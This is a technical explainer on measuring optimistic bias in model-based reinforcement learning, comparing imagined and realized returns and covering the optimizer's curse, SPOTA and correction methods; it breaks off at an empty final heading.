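# Measuring optimistic bias in learned models by comparing predicted and realized returns

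## What a model predicts and what the agent then gets

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Some agents also learn a model that predicts what their actions will lead to, and use it to help choose their behaviour. These agents tend to settle on behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers detect and measure this optimistic bias by comparing the total reward the model predicts for a way of acting with the total reward the agent collects when it actually acts that way.

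### Environments, policies and world models

Jaeger and Geiger (2023) define the basic terms in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game or a kitchen with a robot arm in it. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment produces the next state and a numerical reward. The policy π maps states to actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many methods also apply a discount γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

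A world model learns to predict the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Repeatedly feeding the model its own predicted state and the policy's next action produces an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of states and actions that never occurred in the environment.

Agents use world models in two ways, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes with textbook terms. In decision-time planning, the agent tries out candidate action sequences in the model before it acts. It typically executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. In background planning, the model generates data, and the agent trains its policy on imagined rollouts as if they were real experience. Dreamer 4, one of the systems surveyed in *Physical AI* (2026), learned to play long stretches of Minecraft this way from recorded data. DayDreamer applied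 the method to physical robots, which kept collecting new experience as they trained. *Physical AI* notes that model error in decision-time planning harms the agent's next action, while in background planning it spreads through the updates to the policy.

### The return gap

The imagined return Ĵ(π) is the average discounted sum of rewards that policy π earns in rollouts inside the model. The realized return J(π) is the same average for the same policy in the real environment. The return gap is the difference:

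Δ(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. Its average return is then its success rate. If the model predicts 75% and the robot succeeds 60% of the time, the gap is +15 percentage points, and the prediction was too optimistic. A single positive gap may be due to chance, so optimistic bias strictly means a gap that is positive on average for the policies the agent selects.

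Gaps can be negative too. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, fed its world model the same action sequences the car had executed in the real environment and compared predicted and real rewards at each step. The model overestimated the probability of extreme negative rewards, which came from collisions and driving off the road. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of modelling rare events from limited interaction.

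Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in a learned model because of the model's errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early description of the problem. An agent trained inside a learned model can easily find behaviour that exploits the model's errors and then fails in reality, most often by entering situations unlike the training data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that optimizing for the highest predicted return drives the policy toward states and actions where the model wrongly predicts next states that lead to higher returns than the real ones. The agent doesn't need to intend this. According to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term became settled only after 2018, though engineers had complained of "model bias" for years. That paper also proposes a stricter definition,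 based on pairs of policies that the model and reality rank in opposite orders.

The gap between predicted and realized returns varies widely. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), some policies for balancing an inverted pendulum earned high reward inside the model and close to none in the true environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) made the same comparison on a different balancing task, Acrobot Swingup, and found only small differences. It suggests that the differences were small because the prediction horizon was short and the agent replanned at every step.

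### How to measure it

The measurement is simple enough to write as a recipe.

1. Freeze the world model and the policy. If the agent plans, freeze the planner's settings as well, since planner and model together make up the policy.
2. Draw a set of start states and use the same ones in the model and in the real environment.
3. Fix one horizon (the number of steps) and one discount for both. A predicted return over 15 steps says little about a real return over 500.
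4. Run the policy from every start state, in the model and for real.
5. Subtract the realized return from the imagined return, start state by start state, and average the differences.
6. Attach an interval. With n start states, and s for the standard deviation of the n differences, a 95% interval is roughly ±1.96 × s/√n.

Using the same start states for the predicted and realized returns makes the comparison fairer and narrows the interval around their difference. Some starts are hard both in the model and in the environment, and subtracting one return from the other cancels this shared difficulty.

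*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a similar procedure for methods that predict returns directly, without a world model. The procedure runs extra episodes from random start states under the current policy and compares the return that follows each state and action with the value the agent predicted for them. Repeating this at fixed intervals during training shows when estimates become too optimistic or too pessimistic.

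In step 4, one can either let the policy react to the model's predicted states or replay the actions recorded in the real run, as the *Dreamer-SAC* comparison did. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) tested both with a path-tracking controller. Under replay, an error in the predicted position doesn't affect later commands, but when the controller reacts to predictions, the error changes the next command, which changes the next predicted position, and so on through the rollout. In that study, letting the controller react did not improve agreement with the ranking from real closed-loop runs, even though it seems more realistic.

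To measure the return gap as defined here, the policy must choose its actions in response to the model's predicted states, because Ĵ(π) is the return of a policy, not of a fixed list of actions. Replaying actions recorded in the real environment measures the model's error only along that recorded trajectory. Replay can therefore miss exploitation, in which the policy moves to states where the model overestimates its return.

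### Inaccurate or self-serving

A positive gap for the optimized policy does not yet show that the model's errors favour that policy. The model might overrate everything. To tell these cases apart, one measures the gap a second time, on a comparison policy that nobody optimized against the model. The policy that collected the training data is the natural candidate. Here are two invented models, each with a gap of +10 for the optimized policy:

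| Model and policy | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, comparison policy | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Model A, optimized policy | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Model B, comparison policy | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Model B, optimized policy | 70 | 60 | +10 |

Model A overestimates the return of both policies by 10 points. This doesn't affect the choice between them, because the model still ranks them correctly and predicts the correct improvement of 20 points. Model B predicts the old policy's return exactly but overestimates the new policy's by 10 points, so it predicts an improvement of 30 points when the agent gets 20. The excess gap, Δ(optimized) − Δ(comparison), captures this difference and is 0 for model A and 10 for model B.

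*Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (2026) shows how to build a pair of policies that differ only in whether they received extra training on imagined returns. The experimenters froze a world model and trained a small network to imitate recorded actions. They then copied the network's weights and trained the copy for 1,500 more updates on five-step imagined returns. They used the pair to see what the extra training achieved, but the same design suits a comparison of the two policies' gaps between predicted and realized returns. The penalty on the copy for straying from the imitator would matter in that comparison, because it limits how far the copy could exploit the model's errors.

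The data-collecting policy should have a small gap because it spends its time in states the model has trained on. Almost any other policy will reach unfamiliar states, where the model's errors are larger, but unfamiliarity alone gives no reason for those errors to be favourable. An excess gap that is consistently positive across independently trained agents therefore suggests that the predictions are biased in the agent's favour. Decision analysts have long studied why choosing by predicted return would produce this pattern. The comparison policy's success rate also limits how large its own gap can be: if it succeeds 95% of the time, the model cannot overrate it by more than 5 percentage points.

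### How many trials it takes

Imagined rollouts are easy to run in large numbers, and real ones often are not, so the number of real trials usually limits the precision of the comparison. For a success rate p measured over n independent trials, the 95% interval is about ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The cup-placing robot succeeded in 60% of 50 real trials, which gives an interval of about ±14 points. Its true success rate therefore plausibly lies between 46% and 74%, just below the model's prediction of 75%. With 20 trials, the interval would be about ±21 points, and the same 15-point gap could be due to chance. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 370 trials.

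Excess gaps take even more trials to measure, because they contain two real success rates, each with its own error. With 50 trials per policy and both rates near 60%, the interval on the excess is about ±19 points, even if the imagined returns are exact, so Model B's 10-point excess could not be distinguished from zero. Even with about 185 trials per policy, an excess of that size would only just reach the edge of the interval.

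These intervals also describe only one frozen model and one frozen policy. Determining whether a training method produces optimistic agents requires many training runs, not just repeated episodes with a single agent. *Dream-MPC* used three training seeds with ten test episodes each, which is enough to notice a collapse but gives weak evidence about subtler effects.

It is best to report each gap next to the realized return, because the same absolute error can be trivial or large depending on the size of the return. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) gives the example of predictions of −990 and −11 that are both off by 10. The error is trivial for the first prediction but about as large as the second prediction itself.

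### Calibration

When a model gives probabilities, one can also measure its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose an agent carries out 100 plans, each of which the model gave an 80% chance of success. If 80 succeed, the model is calibrated at that level, and if 60 succeed, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The evaluation of *DreamTrue* (2026), a robot world model that generates video, made a related comparison using success rates. Each world model predicted the outcomes of 240 action trajectories from four robot policies, and the predicted success rates were compared with the true ones over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. For the baseline model, the best-fitting line was y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true rate and y the predicted one. This line predicts nearly 9% success for a policy that never succeeds and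 is almost exactly right for one that always does. The baseline's optimism was therefore concentrated in the failing policies, where it showed completed tasks after failed grasps. DreamTrue's own line was close to the diagonal. Its average signed error was only +0.42 points, but its average absolute error was 7.08 because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the signed average. A signed average near zero therefore does not rule out sizeable errors on individual policies, including the one an agent chooses.

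The same holds for calibration. If a model gives each of 100 plans an 80% chance of success and 80 succeed, its predictions are well calibrated for that batch. But an agent that runs only ten of those plans, chosen for a feature the model overvalues, may see only five succeed.

### Where the gap comes from

A world model that predicts both states and rewards can be wrong about either, and both errors enter the gap. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a bound that keeps them apart:

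|Δ(π)| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

Here ε_rew is the model's largest reward error over all states and actions, and ε_dyn is its largest error about the next state. The factor C grows with the discount factor γ and with how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes in their inputs. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to one point of return. The bound holds only if small deviations die out quickly enough along a rollout. It limits the size of the gap but not its direction, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. Timor and colleagues found that the bound held in all 525 configurations they tested, but the median actual gap was only about 1.5% of what the bound allowed, so measuring the gap still requires running the policy.

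If the learned reward model accepts real states as input, we can measure how much of the gap between imagined and true return comes from wrong dynamics and how much from wrong rewards by scoring the real rollouts with the learned reward. For example, if the imagined return is 70, the real rollouts score 64 under the learned reward, and the true return is 60, then 6 points of the gap come from wrong dynamics and 4 from wrong rewards.

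Errors in the reward predictor and the dynamics also interact. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) points out that the model computes its rewards from imagined states, so even a reward predictor that is accurate at every step degrades as those states drift. In the simplest case it analyses, without discounting, the part of the error bound due to the reward predictor grows in proportion to the horizon, while the part due to the dynamics grows with the square of the horizon.

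Long rollouts are risky, so many methods roll the model forward only a few steps and then add a learned value, which estimates all the reward still to come. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) defines the planner's return estimate this way, as predicted rewards for H steps plus γᴴ times the value of the last imagined state, and notes that a planner can exploit inaccuracies in any component.

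The value estimate can be by far the largest source of optimistic bias. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the learned values of TD-MPC2, a widely used planning agent, with the average discounted return over 100 real episodes. The values were 15% too high on Hopper-Stand, a simulated task with four action dimensions, and 2159% too high on a humanoid running task with 61. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch: the planner collects the data, but the learned values describe a separate policy that seldom acts, so errors in those values go uncorrected.

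Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took methods that train on short rollouts from a fixed dataset and removed dynamics error by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones. Performance collapsed in most of the environments they tried. They attribute this to states that can appear only at the last step of a short rollout. Training uses the values of these states as targets but never corrects them, and the policy then learns to reach whichever of them are overestimated. Wrong rewards alone could explain the exploding value estimates only if the rewards in the rollouts were on the order of 10⁸, but they stayed below 10.

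This affects step 3 of the recipe. If the imagined return ends in a learned value, it covers all future reward, so the real episodes have to continue past the point where the imagined rollout stops. If the model can be run to the full horizon, an additional rollout of that length without the value term shows how much of the gap came from the value estimate.

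## Why the option with the best prediction tends to disappoint, since 1989

A model can overrate the policy an agent chooses even if its errors favour no policy in particular. Suppose ten policies are each truly worth 100, and the model's prediction for each contains a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The highest prediction will be about 115 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. An agent that picks that policy will get 100.

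| Policies compared | Average highest prediction | Realized return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 100 | +15 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 | +25 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 | +32 |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies but in proportion to the size of the errors, so doubling the standard deviation to 20 raises the best of ten predictions to about 131.

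The assumption that policies have independent errors is often unrealistic. Two policies that differ only slightly visit similar states, so they share most of their errors. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate for 1,000 policies halves, to about 16 points. An optimizer that tries a million near-copies of one policy may therefore produce a smaller overestimate than one that tries a hundred very different policies.

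Prediction errors also tend to be larger for some policies than for others, and choosing the highest prediction favours the policies with larger errors. If ten policies are again each worth 100, but five have errors with a standard deviation of 2 and five have errors with a standard deviation of 20, the highest prediction will belong to one of the policies with larger errors about 95% of the time.

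### Why the maximum is biased

The general argument takes one line. Let J₁, …, Jₖ be the true returns of k policies and Ĵ₁, …, Ĵₖ the predictions, each correct on average. Let policy m be the truly best one. The highest prediction can't be lower than the prediction for policy m, so

E[max Ĵᵢ] ≥ E[Ĵₘ] = Jₘ = max E[Ĵᵢ]

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function, such as the maximum, is at least the function's value at the average. The inequality is strict whenever another policy sometimes gets a higher prediction than policy m. Since the chosen policy can't be worth more than Jₘ, its return gap is then positive on average.

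The argument assumes only that the errors for each policy average out to zero when the model is retrained many times on fresh data. The errors need not be normal or independent. The result is therefore a tendency across many trained models, and any single model may still underrate the policy it selects.

### From linear programs to the optimizer's curse

*Is Optimization Optimistically Biased?*, by Hobbs and Hepenstal, appeared in a water resources journal in 1989. According to *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019), Hobbs and Hepenstal proved that optimization is optimistically biased for linear programs, which maximize a weighted sum under linear constraints, when the weights contain estimation errors. They also demonstrated the bias in a nonlinear problem. Errors in the weights can produce this bias even if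 the errors themselves are unbiased.

In 1999, Mak, Morton and Wood studied how to estimate how far a given solution is from the best one when the uncertain quantities can only be sampled. They proposed drawing fresh samples, finding the best solution for each, and comparing the given solution with those solutions. They also showed that the bias shrinks, on average, as the samples get larger.

Smith and Winkler gave the effect its current name in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proposed a Bayesian correction. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe it as a weighted average of each estimate and a prior mean:

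corrected value = α × prediction + (1 − α) × prior mean, with α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across options, and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. If the prediction errors are much larger than the differences between the options' true values, α is close to 0 and the correction moves every prediction most of the way to the mean.

Now suppose the ten policies' true values differ, varying around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, while the prediction errors stay the same size as before. The predictions then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the highest prediction is about 122 on average. With α = 0.5, the correction moves it halfway back to 100, to about 111, which is also the average true value of the chosen policy.

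When all predictions are equally noisy, the correction changes the forecasts but not which option is chosen. When the noise is unequal, it can change the choice too. Suppose policy A has a prediction of 120 with an error of 20, and policy B has a prediction of 110 with an error of 5. The corrected values are 104 for A and 108 for B, so the choice changes from A to B.

The correction is accurate only if its two variances are. If the ten policies are all worth 100 but the analyst assumes that they vary by 10, the highest prediction, 115, shrinks to about 108 instead of 100. Berman and colleagues estimate the spread of true values from the data rather than assuming it, but note that this estimate is noisy when there are few options. Shrinkage can also make the estimate too low for an option that really is far better than the rest.

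### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues brought this work into robot learning. Their setting is domain randomization, in which a policy trains on many simulators with different masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on. Let Ĵₙ(π) be the average return of policy π over n sampled simulators, and J(π) its average over the whole distribution from which the simulators come. They define the simulation optimization bias as

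bₙ = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π) ≥ 0

The optimistic bias is the difference between the best score on the sample and the best achievable score on the whole distribution. It shrinks on average as the number of sampled simulators, n, grows, because a policy has to do well on more simulators at once and can gain less from the quirks of any one of them.

The bias is not quite the return gap, because the policy that scores best on the sample, π̂, is usually not the truly best policy, π*. Its shortfall, G(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂), is known as the optimality gap. Adding and subtracting J(π*) gives

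E[Δ(π̂)] = E[Ĵₙ(π̂)] − E[J(π̂)]
= (E[Ĵₙ(π̂)] − J(π*)) + (J(π*) − E[J(π̂)])
= bₙ + E[G(π̂)]

So the expected return gap of the chosen policy is the simulation optimization bias plus the policy's expected shortfall from the optimum.

A large return gap doesn't show that the agent missed a better policy, because the gap can be mostly or entirely bias. When all ten policies are worth 100, the whole gap of 15 points is bias, since no policy is better than another. When their true values vary, the best prediction averages 121.8, the best true value 115.4 and the chosen policy's true value 110.9. The gap of 10.9 points then consists of 6.4 points of bias and 4.5 points of shortfall.

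Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who wants to be shot as low as possible and can only adjust the spring. Gravity and the spring differ between the planets, and the person has to pick one setting without knowing which planet it is. With 30 sampled cases, the bias is about 0.91 metres, meaning that the best average height on the sample is 0.91 metres lower than the best setting can really achieve. A calculation from their parameters shows that the chosen setting also shoots the person about 0.91 metres higher than the best setting would. The real shot therefore goes about 1.8 metres higher, on average, than the sample suggested.

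### SPOTA, a stopping rule based on the shortfall

Nobody can compute the bias or the shortfall exactly, because both depend on the unknown best policy. Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper limit instead. Their algorithm, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), works in rounds:

1. Sample a set of simulators, initially five, and train a candidate policy on them.
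2. Sample a fresh set, initially a single simulator, and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulators, with the same start states and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
4. If a difference is negative, look for another reference policy that does better on that simulator. If none beats the candidate, set the difference to zero.
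5. Average the differences and compute an upper confidence bound on the average.
6. Stop if the bound is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, add simulators and train a new candidate.

Each reference policy has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used for the comparison and the candidate didn't. The expected difference is therefore the candidate's true shortfall plus the bias for the reference's number of simulators. The return gap has the same two components. SPOTA gives each reference fewer simulators than the candidate, and the bias is larger for smaller samples. The estimate should therefore err on the side of caution, provided that training finds the best policy each time.

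To compute the bound, SPOTA draws 1,000 samples with replacement from the list of differences and averages each one. The bound is twice the original average minus the 5th percentile of these resampled averages. For example, if the original average is 40 and the 5th percentile is 34, the bound is 46, and the true shortfall should be below that with about 95% probability.

Each round requires 21 training runs, and with the initial settings only a fifth of the simulated data goes into training the candidate. Muratore and colleagues point out that training one policy on all the data would probably make it more robust, but would leave nothing to compare it with.

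The stopping rule also reintroduces some selection. SPOTA keeps producing candidates until one passes, so a candidate can pass because its shortfall was underestimated by chance. The 95% confidence level applies to a single bound, not to the first of several to fall below the threshold.

A first version of the method appeared in 2018. The 2019 paper added the derivation of the bias, the handling of negative differences and the first tests on real machines. One machine tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. No policy was trained on the hardware.

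| | Ball balancer | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| SPOTA's threshold | 50 | 60 |
| Final bound on the shortfall | 46.42 | 55.14 |
| Real trials per policy | 40 | 10 |
| Length of each trial | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Successes after training on one standard simulator | 2 | 0 |

The policies in the last row had solved the task in simulation, so their return gaps were very large. SPOTA's policies succeeded on the hardware in most cases. So did those of EPOpt, an earlier method that also trains on randomized simulators but doesn't estimate the shortfall. The experiments therefore provide good evidence for randomization but only weak evidence for the bound. Testing the bound would require knowing how well the best possible policy does on the real machine.

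SPOTA also assumes that the real system is drawn from the same distribution as the simulators. All the cart-pole simulators share one set of equations, so varying the mass or the friction can't add an effect that the equations leave out. Every policy did worse on the real cart-pole than in simulation, which Muratore and colleagues believe was due to unmodelled effects between the rack and a worn plastic gear. If so, more simulators of the same kind would have made the bound tighter without making it more accurate for the real cart-pole. Even if the assumption holds, the bound limits the average shortfall over the distribution, so the shortfall on a particular robot may exceed it.

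### Correcting the estimate with a formula

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, estimate the overoptimism directly from the data that produced the decision. Each observation used to evaluate the decision also pulled it towards whatever would have worked well for that observation, so the decision looks better on the old data than it will on new data.

For each observation, they multiply how far it moved the decision by how strongly its own cost responds to that move. The average of these products, divided by the number of observations n, gives the correction. For a smooth problem without constraints, where the decision minimizes the average cost on the data, this becomes

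expected true cost ≈ expected cost on the data + Tr(H⁻¹V)/n

H is the curvature of the average cost at the best decision, V measures how much the slope of the cost varies between observations, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The criterion generalizes the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models with different numbers of parameters.

Suppose an agent must choose a number, and its loss is the squared distance between that number and a random quantity with a variance of 100. The best choice is the true mean, which gives an average loss of 100. The agent instead chooses the average of ten observations. Its loss averages 90 on those observations and 110 on new ones. In the formula, H is 2 and V is 400, so the correction is 200/10 = 20, which equals the difference. Half of the difference is bias (90 instead of 100) and half is shortfall (110 instead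 of 100). In practice, V must also be estimated from the ten observations, which lowers the average correction to 18.

The formula is faster than leave-one-out cross-validation, which corrects the same bias but requires solving the problem n times, each time without one observation, instead of once. Iyengar and colleagues tested the formula on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, where the task was to choose how cautious the optimization should be. The uncorrected estimate understated the cost, and five-fold cross-validation overstated it because each fit used only 80% of the data. The formula's estimate followed the true cost curve closely enough to identify the best setting.

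But the formula needs a cost that changes smoothly with the decision and has invertible curvature. It therefore doesn't apply to a choice among ten separate policies, or to the linear programs of 1989 unless one smooths them first. It also needs the cost of any decision on every past observation. Investors can calculate what any small portfolio would have earned from past asset prices. A robot's log records only the results of the actions it took, so the criterion can't simply replace a real test of a policy optimized in a world model.

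### What the correction is for

Berman and colleagues point out that people who correct for the winner's curse, another name for the same effect, may want to know three different things. They study experiments that compare several treatments and then adopt the one with the best average result:

- The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value. For a policy chosen by its imagined return, this is the return gap.
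- The *global* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best treatment. Its average corresponds to the simulation optimization bias.
- *Regret* is the true value of the best treatment minus that of the winner, which is the shortfall.

The selective curse minus the global curse equals regret, which restates the decomposition derived above. So one corrected number usually can't be right for both curses. In the example with varying true values, lowering the best prediction from 122 to 111 gives the right forecast for the chosen policy but understates the best available policy, which is worth 115.

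Berman and colleagues tested corrections for this bias by simulating experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each setting 20,000 times. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting removed the bias best. This method picks a winner on one half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best, because the better treatment nearly always won and a correction only added noise. Some resampling methods overcorrected and made the winner look worse than it was.

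Choosing with all the data and no correction always gave the lowest regret. Suppose two treatments differ by 0.2 standard deviations and each has 50 participants. By the formula Berman and colleagues give, the worse one is chosen about 16% of the time. Choosing with only half the data raises that to 24%. An agent's designer who wants both a good policy and an unbiased forecast should therefore select the policy with all the data and then measure its return in new trials.

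The only source of error in these simulations is noise. Each participant's outcome is a measurement of the treatment they received, so each average is correct in expectation. But a world model predicts the returns of policies that nobody has run, and its errors don't necessarily average out to zero.

### Scoring the policy with a second model

If the chosen policy disappoints because the same errors affect both its selection and its evaluation, one remedy is to train a second model on separate data and use it to score the policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows when this works and when it fails.

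They consider policies that assign a treatment to each person, and write R(x, t) for the second model's error when it predicts the outcome of treatment t for a person with characteristics x. The policy's expected score is its true value plus the average of R over the treatments it chooses. If R is pure noise with mean zero, and the second model's data was not used to choose the policy, this average is zero and the bias disappears. The bias remains if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

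In the example of ten policies each worth 100, suppose the two models' errors have the same standard deviation, 10, and a correlation of ρ. If the first model overestimates the chosen policy by 15 points, the second will overestimate it by 15 × ρ points on average. The second model's average prediction is then 100 if ρ = 0, about 108 if ρ = 0.5, and 115 if ρ = 1.

Bastani and colleagues use two constructed cases to prove that a second model can fail completely. In the first, the outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment until just before the maximum dose, then drops to zero. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is 100 and lies at 99% of the maximum dose, the line predicts 99.5 at the maximum, so the optimizer chooses that dose, and the real outcome is 0. Yet the line's typical error over all doses is less than 6 points. A second line fitted to separate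 data will be the same if both datasets are large, because the error comes from using a straight line.

A more flexible model does not necessarily solve this. In the other case, the model can represent the truth exactly, but the fitting method is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep the estimates stable. People go to place A or place B, and their outcome is 10x in either place, where x is a personal characteristic with mean zero. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so there is little evidence on whether x matters equally in both places or has an extra effect at B. Ridge regression attributes half of the effect to x in general and half to x at B specifically. For someone with x = −1, the model predicts −10 at B, which is right, and −5 at A, which is too high. The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A and predicts an average gain of about 2 points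 per person, when the real gain is zero.

A second model, fitted to separate data, splits the effect in the same way and predicts the same gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that the overestimate can persist while the model's average error on the original data goes to zero. In their proof, place A becomes rarer as the dataset grows. They acknowledge that in an ordinary setting with a correctly specified model, the bias would disappear with enough data. The amount needed depends on how often the data contain the choices that the new policy makes. The same issue arises for world models in rarely visited states.

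They also tested the problem in a simulation of refugee resettlement, modelled on published work that uses predicted employment to assign refugees to places in the United States. They generated the outcomes so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. In each of 250 runs, a model learned from 33,000 past cases and then assigned 1,000 new refugees to 43 places. When they used the same model to evaluate its own assignments, the estimated gains were around 60%, within the 22–75% range published for real data.

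Scoring with models fitted to resampled versions of the training data gave mixed results. The false gain was at least as large as before for a penalized regression, and smaller but still substantial for boosted decision trees. It nearly vanished for a type of random forest, though not in other versions of the simulation. Resampled datasets overlap, so these results don't test scoring with a second model fitted to separate data. The case against that remedy rests on the two constructed examples.

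A policy can be a real improvement even when the forecast of its benefits is biased. As Bastani and colleagues say, the simulation doesn't show that the published assignment methods are useless. When they shared their criticism before publication, Bansak and colleagues, who had proposed one of the methods, produced new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes. Bastani and colleagues say these estimates rigorously establish gains.

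The practice they criticize is common. Among papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024, they found 55 that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions. Among those 53, 35 evaluated the decision with the same model used to choose it, and only four fitted an evaluation model to separate data.

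The alternative is to use real outcomes. If the past assignments were random with known probabilities, one can keep only the people whose actual assignment matches the new policy's choice and weight each by the inverse of that assignment's probability. The resulting estimate is unbiased on data that played no part in choosing the policy. It is also very noisy, because with 43 equally likely places, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match.

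A combined estimator reduces the noise. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and adds a correction based on how far real outcomes in the matched cases differed from the model's predictions. The result is unbiased no matter how bad the model is, although a bad model widens the confidence interval.

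## Why average prediction error can miss the bias, since 2002

Developers usually judge a world model by its validation error, which is its average prediction error on held-out data, most often one step ahead. Measuring it requires no new trials in the real environment. But a model with very low validation error can still be badly wrong about the policy that an optimizer chooses.

### The simulation lemma

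In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved a condition under which a model predicts returns accurately, known as the simulation lemma. Suppose an environment has N states, and all of the model's rewards and transition probabilities are within α of the true ones. The model's predicted return for any policy is then within ε of the true return, provided that

α ≤ constant × (ε/(NTG))²

Here T is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible, and G is the largest return possible in T steps. Since α scales with the square of ε, halving ε means cutting α to a quarter. Kearns and Singh estimated the probabilities by counting transitions, so their guarantee requires 16 times as many visits to each state when ε is halved.

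The lemma covers every policy, including one optimized against the model, because it assumes the model is accurate for every state and action, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

Kearns and Singh's algorithm doesn't need an accurate model of the whole environment. It treats a state as known only after the agent has visited it enough times, and for planning it replaces all other states with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so this replacement can only lower a policy's predicted return. Neural world models produce a prediction for any state and action, however unfamiliar, and usually have no such safeguard.

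### An exact formula for the return gap

The lemma only bounds the gap, but a short argument gives the gap's exact value. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) uses this argument for models with a known reward function, and the argument also works when the model predicts rewards.

Let Wⱼ be the average return when the policy runs for j steps in the real environment and then continues in the model. W₀ is the imagined return Ĵ(π), and Wⱼ approaches the realized return J(π) as j grows. The gap is therefore the sum of the changes along the way:

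Δ(π) = (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + (W₂ − W₃) + …

Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ have the same first j steps. They differ only in whether the next reward and the next state come from the model or from the environment, and after that both continue in the model. If the policy takes action a in state s at that point, the difference is

b(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + γ × (E_model[V̂(s′)] − E_real[V̂(s′)])

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and r is the true reward. V̂(s′) is the return the model predicts for the policy from the next state s′. E_model averages V̂(s′) over the next states the model predicts, and E_real averages it over the next states that actually follow.

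A difference that arises after j steps counts γʲ times as much as one at the start. Adding them all up gives

Δ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × (average of b(s, a) over the policy's real occupancy)

Occupancy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair, and these shares sum to 1. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) prove the same identity by subtracting the equations that define the two value functions. Their version has the opposite sign because they subtract the imagined return from the realized one.

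The identity weights the error in each situation by how often the policy encounters that situation in reality, whereas validation error weights it by how often the situation appears in the held-out data, which usually come from a different policy.

The sign of each error also matters. With γ = 0.99, the gap is zero if b is +0.1 at half of the policy's steps and −0.1 at the other half, with equal discounted weight. If b is +0.1 at every step, the gap is +10. The average absolute error is 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. If b is +0.1 for every state and action under every policy, all policies have the same gap of 10 points, as with Model A in the first section.

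Errors in predicting the next state affect the gap only through V̂. Suppose a model predicts the wrong colour for the kitchen curtains in every frame. If its predicted return doesn't depend on the curtains, this adds nothing to the gap. But if the model places a cup one centimetre too far to the left, and that centimetre determines whether the cup stands on the shelf or falls off, the error can change the gap by as much as the whole reward. The error measured in pixels would still be far larger for the curtains than for the cup.

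*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) built models with the same total error, distributed differently across the parts of the state. It compared 55 models, some constructed and some learned, using one planner. The planner could perform much better with one model than with another that had nearly identical total error, and the models' ranking could change with the task even though their total error did not. Some learned models with similar average error were consistently wrong about rare events that decided the outcome.

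The average in the identity is over real states, so computing it requires taking real steps with the policy in question. One can audit a trained policy this way.

### Pushing at a wall

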